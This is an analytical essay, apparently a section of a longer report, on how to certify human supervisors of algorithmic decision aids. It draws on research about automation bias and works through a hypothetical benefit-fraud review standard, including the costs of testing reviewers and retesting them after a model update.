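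Green concludes that human oversight can do harm by making a poor algorithm look safe. Agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction. He accepts that training reduces automation bias but not that it eliminates it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their staff can oversee an algorithm, and to get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption.

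There is evidence on the other side, some of which Green cites. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the research also measured people who had not been selected through a test of their ability to catch errors. The research is a good reason not to assume that review works, but it is weaker evidence that no one could do it well. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

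Green's demand for proof should come first, but an agency can't meet it without choosing which reviewers and working conditions to test. A useful standard would therefore qualify a person to supervise a particular version of an aid under stated conditions. If a reviewer passed with ten minutes for each case, her result is poor evidence of what she can do with two minutes.

### Who takes the blame

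Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The driver could still have been at fault, but other people's decisions had made her the last safeguard.

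Certification can make it easier to blame the human when a system fails. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. Certifying supervisors could have the same effect, because an employer could show that a supervisor was qualified and treat any error she missed as her fault.

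A certificate could also protect a supervisor if it records what she was tested on. Suppose she qualified on version 3 of an aid, with a measured catch rate of 90%. If her employer has since installed version 4 and doubled her queue, the record helps trace responsibility to those decisions. The recorded rate also shows that some misses are normal. If she sees 200 wrong outputs a year and works as well as she did in the test, she will miss about 20 of them. A standard should treat misses within the tested rate as a known limit of the safeguard, and call for a negligence investigation only where there is other evidence of negligence.

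This argument rests on individual cases, and no one has compared how certified and uncertified supervisors fare after accidents. Operators are also not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, by which time the manufacturer had been found at fault. Good records may help investigators reach such a conclusion sooner.

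### When people redo the machine's work

A certificate means little if supervisors disagree about what the job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI that had marked student tests, and told them that university rules required a person to check the marks and identify possible errors. The graders had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

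Most of them started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless. One said the layout of the answers had pulled her back into old grading habits. Forming an independent answer, as they did, is one of the better ways to resist a wrong suggestion, but nobody can do it properly in 15 seconds.

The graders suggested other approaches that would catch different errors. Some wanted to look for points the AI had awarded wrongly. Others wanted to check students who had narrowly failed, or to start with the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to grade. Graders with the same certificate could therefore protect different students. The employer has to define which outputs they must check, which errors matter most and how much time they have.

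Two of the four groups in Faas and colleagues' study designed a screen without an "accept" button for each test, so that users would not feel obliged to re-grade everything. This is a reasonable idea for low-stakes marking, but the researchers did not measure how many errors anyone caught. It would be a poor choice for payments or diagnoses that each need a decision.

### What the supervisor should have to show

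A qualification standard should first test whether a supervisor can do the task without the aid, because she can't catch the aid's errors much more often than she would be right alone. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Skilled readers caught more errors in several medical experiments, and the results for passport officers showed that years of service can't replace a test. The main objection is that typical cases may not show whether she is good at the ones the aid gets wrong, so the test should include many of those.

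A qualification standard should require training on the current system, because errors differ between systems and versions, and people may carry trust from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed the same trust in other, possibly less capable ones. The other evidence comes mostly from accidents and is moderate at best. Such training also goes out of date quickly and depends on the supplier disclosing what has changed.

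A qualification standard should require exposure to each kind of failure. Staged errors have the best experimental support of any training method covered here, but the evidence comes from small groups of students tested within hours of training. The main objection is that trainers can't stage failures nobody has discovered yet.

A qualification standard should require a test of both error rates, because only a test can show whether a supervisor catches wrong outputs without overriding too many correct ones. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) proposes something similar for the EU's AI Act, with studies of whether overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. The mathematical case for such a test is strong, and in airport screening, scores on planted threats partly predict performance on real ones. Planted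 errors may still be easier to catch than natural ones, and a good test takes many hours.

A qualification standard should require a supervised probation. During a person's first weeks of supervising an aid, a colleague should decide some of the same cases again. This could reveal habits that an exam misses, such as rushing at the end of the day. The evidence for this requirement is mainly professional practice, including the supervised readings that American mammogram readers must complete. The colleague should not see the aid's output or the first decision, because she may follow the same bad advice.

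### What the employer should have to provide

A supervisor needs enough time for each case and the authority to overrule the aid without asking permission. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues draw on, list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Training mainly supplies the knowledge. The experimental evidence on competing tasks and the effort of correcting an error is strong by the standards of this field, though much of it comes from laboratories and online workers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* raises the possibility of limiting how long an overseer works at a stretch. Careful checking may use up the time the aid was supposed to save, and if so, the employer should count that time when deciding whether to buy the aid.

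The standard should require refreshers and unaided practice to protect skills that supervisors no longer use. The evidence for this is indirect. Pilots lost some thinking skills, and the Polish colonoscopy doctors found fewer growths when they worked without AI. Nobody has established the right interval between sessions. Closed cases with known answers suit unaided practice best, because nobody loses the benefit of the aid.

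Outsiders need records because an organisation chart doesn't show whether a supervisor has real power to override. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a regulator can verify that power no better than a client can. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive in 2025, so the paper predicts that contracts will settle the question until late 2027, if anything does. A client could use a contract to demand test results for the current version of the aid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight arrangements, includes outside bodies that can order retraining, restrict an aid's use or withdraw certification.

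Audits have little experimental evidence behind them, but the FBI's gap between stated and completed training shows why training should be checked. Auditors may, however, measure the wrong thing. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping, but Green warns that people often override algorithms for the worse, and a target for overrides would reward those mistakes. Records should show how often supervisors were right to overrule the aid, which again requires cases with known answers.

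### A standard for benefit-fraud reviewers

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a program that gives each claim a fraud risk score and recommends suspending payment if the score is high. Forty reviewers each decide 150 flagged claims a week, spending ten minutes on each, and can confirm the suspension or clear the claimant. The program is right on 95% of the claims it flags.

A reviewer catches an error when she clears an honest claimant, and makes a false override when she clears a fraudulent one. The agency has decided that wrongly suspending an honest person is four times as harmful as paying a fraudulent claim. This is an understandable value judgement. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues describe, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

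The agency's standard might read as follows:

- **Skill:** The reviewer decides 30 closed claims without the score, and does as well as the agency's experienced investigators.
- **Training:** She learns the current version and practises on every known kind of wrong flag, with feedback.
- **Test:** She clears at least 55 of 61 planted wrong flags and confirms at least 57 of 62 right ones.
- **Probation:** A colleague who can't see the score or her decision decides 60 of her live claims again.
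- **Conditions:** She has ten minutes a claim, can clear a flag without permission and has no target for overrides.
- **Renewal:** She repeats the test every year, and decides two closed claims a month without the score.
- **Updates:** The agency tests reviewers again when the program's errors change.
- **Records:** An outside auditor can see the results for each version.

A separate team should also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. Reviewers never see these claims, so they can't catch the frauds that the program misses.

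The test's pass marks are lower than the strict ones derived earlier. Under the strict marks, a reviewer would have to clear 59 of the 61 wrong flags to show a catch rate of at least 90%, and confirm all 62 right flags to show that she did more good than harm with all mistakes counted equally. A good reviewer who catches 95% of wrong flags and clears only 2% of right ones would pass both parts about 12% of the time, so in a team of 40 people like her, about five would pass.

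The agency instead requires evidence of a catch rate of at least 80%. With its four-to-one weighting, the limit on false overrides is then

(0.05 × 0.8 × 4) / 0.95 = 16.8%

A reviewer at either limit has less than a 5% chance of passing that part. The good reviewer now passes both parts about 97% of the time, so about 39 of the 40 would qualify. The 16.8% limit follows from the four-to-one weighting, so anyone who thinks the limit is too generous to fraudsters would need to dispute that weighting.

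Half the test claims contain errors, so the agency should spread them out rather than give them as one long exam. It can mix about 12 a week into each reviewer's normal queue for ten weeks, which keeps the overall share of wrong flags near 8%. All the test claims are closed cases, so nobody loses a payment because of the test.

The hours depend on several more assumptions.

| Requirement | Assumption | Hours per reviewer | Hours for 40 |
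|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaided skill test** | 30 claims at 20 minutes | 10 | 400 |
| **Training on the program** | One day | 8 | 320 |
| **Practice with staged errors** | A day and a half, including feedback | 12 | 480 |
| **Test with the program** | 123 claims at 10 minutes | 20.5 | 820 |
| **Probation** | A colleague's time on 60 claims | 10 | 400 |
| **Total** | | **60.5** | **2,420** |

That is about 5% of the time the team spends on flagged claims in a 46-week year. In each later year, the repeated test and the unaided practice would take about 1,140 hours. Preparing the first set of 153 test claims would add roughly 300 hours, at two hours each, and retakes would need fresh claims. These figures are for one invented agency. The 20 hours of training and practice are a guess, and the test results will show whether that number needs to change.

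### After a model update

Suppose late wage reports from employers caused most of the old version's wrong flags. Reviewers know this pattern and catch 97% of those errors, but they catch only half of the rarer wrong flags on people who share an address with another claimant. The supplier then releases a new version that handles late wage reports much better but shared addresses much worse.

| | Old version | New version |
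|---|---|---|
| **Flags that are right** | 95% | 98% |
| **Wrong flags caused by late wage reports** | 95% | 30% |
| **Wrong flags caused by shared addresses** | 5% | 70% |
| **Reviewers' overall catch rate** | 95% | 64% |
| **Honest claimants suspended per 10,000 flags** | 27 | 72 |

The supplier can truthfully say that it has cut wrong flags by more than half, but almost three times as many honest people lose their payments. In every 10,000 flags, the new version wrongly flags 140 people over a shared address, up from 25. Reviewers miss half of those errors, although they are no less careful than before and their certificates are all still valid.

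The agency can discover this before the release by running both versions on closed claims. If the kinds of error have not changed, it may not need to retest anyone. Here it would need to retest, and a sample of reviewers would be enough to reveal the problem. Ten reviewers could each decide 12 of the new version's wrong flags, which would take 20 hours in total. At their old catch rate they would clear about 114 of the 120 flags, but with the new version they would clear about 77.

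A four-hour session on shared addresses would take 160 staff hours across the whole team, and reviewers would then take another test. Until they pass, the agency would protect more honest claimants by keeping the old version. If the supplier won't allow that, a second reviewer could decide every flag that involves a shared address.

There is little direct evidence for requalification. The 737 Max crashes show what can happen when people don't know about new software, and Kahn and colleagues advise organisations to update their policies as technology changes. But none of the studies covered here measured how often supervisors caught errors before and after an update. The comparison on closed claims is also limited because the archive contains only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

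### When to change the task or withdraw the aid

If reviewers take the session and still catch only half of the shared-address errors, the claim file may not show whether two people at one address live as a couple or rent separate rooms. More training won't help a reviewer who lacks that evidence. The agency should instead change the task, for example by having reviewers call the claimant before any suspension, or by stopping the program from recommending suspension because of a shared address.

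Sometimes it is better to take the person out of the decision. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle for take-off and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

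A benefits agency can't borrow that solution as easily. A launch has a clear goal and engineers can test the computer thoroughly, whereas a decision to stop someone's income may depend on circumstances that no score includes. Green separates such cases by how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion, and have people decide alone when it needs a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, he would keep human decisions unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves them.

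The agency should withdraw its program if skilled reviewers with enough time can't pass the test and no change to the task solves the problem, or if they pass but the remaining harm is unacceptable. Even with the old version and good reviewers, 27 honest people in every 10,000 flagged temporarily lose their income, and the agency has to be willing to defend that number. Green adds that some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate the algorithm is, and that better reviewers would only make those uses harder to challenge.
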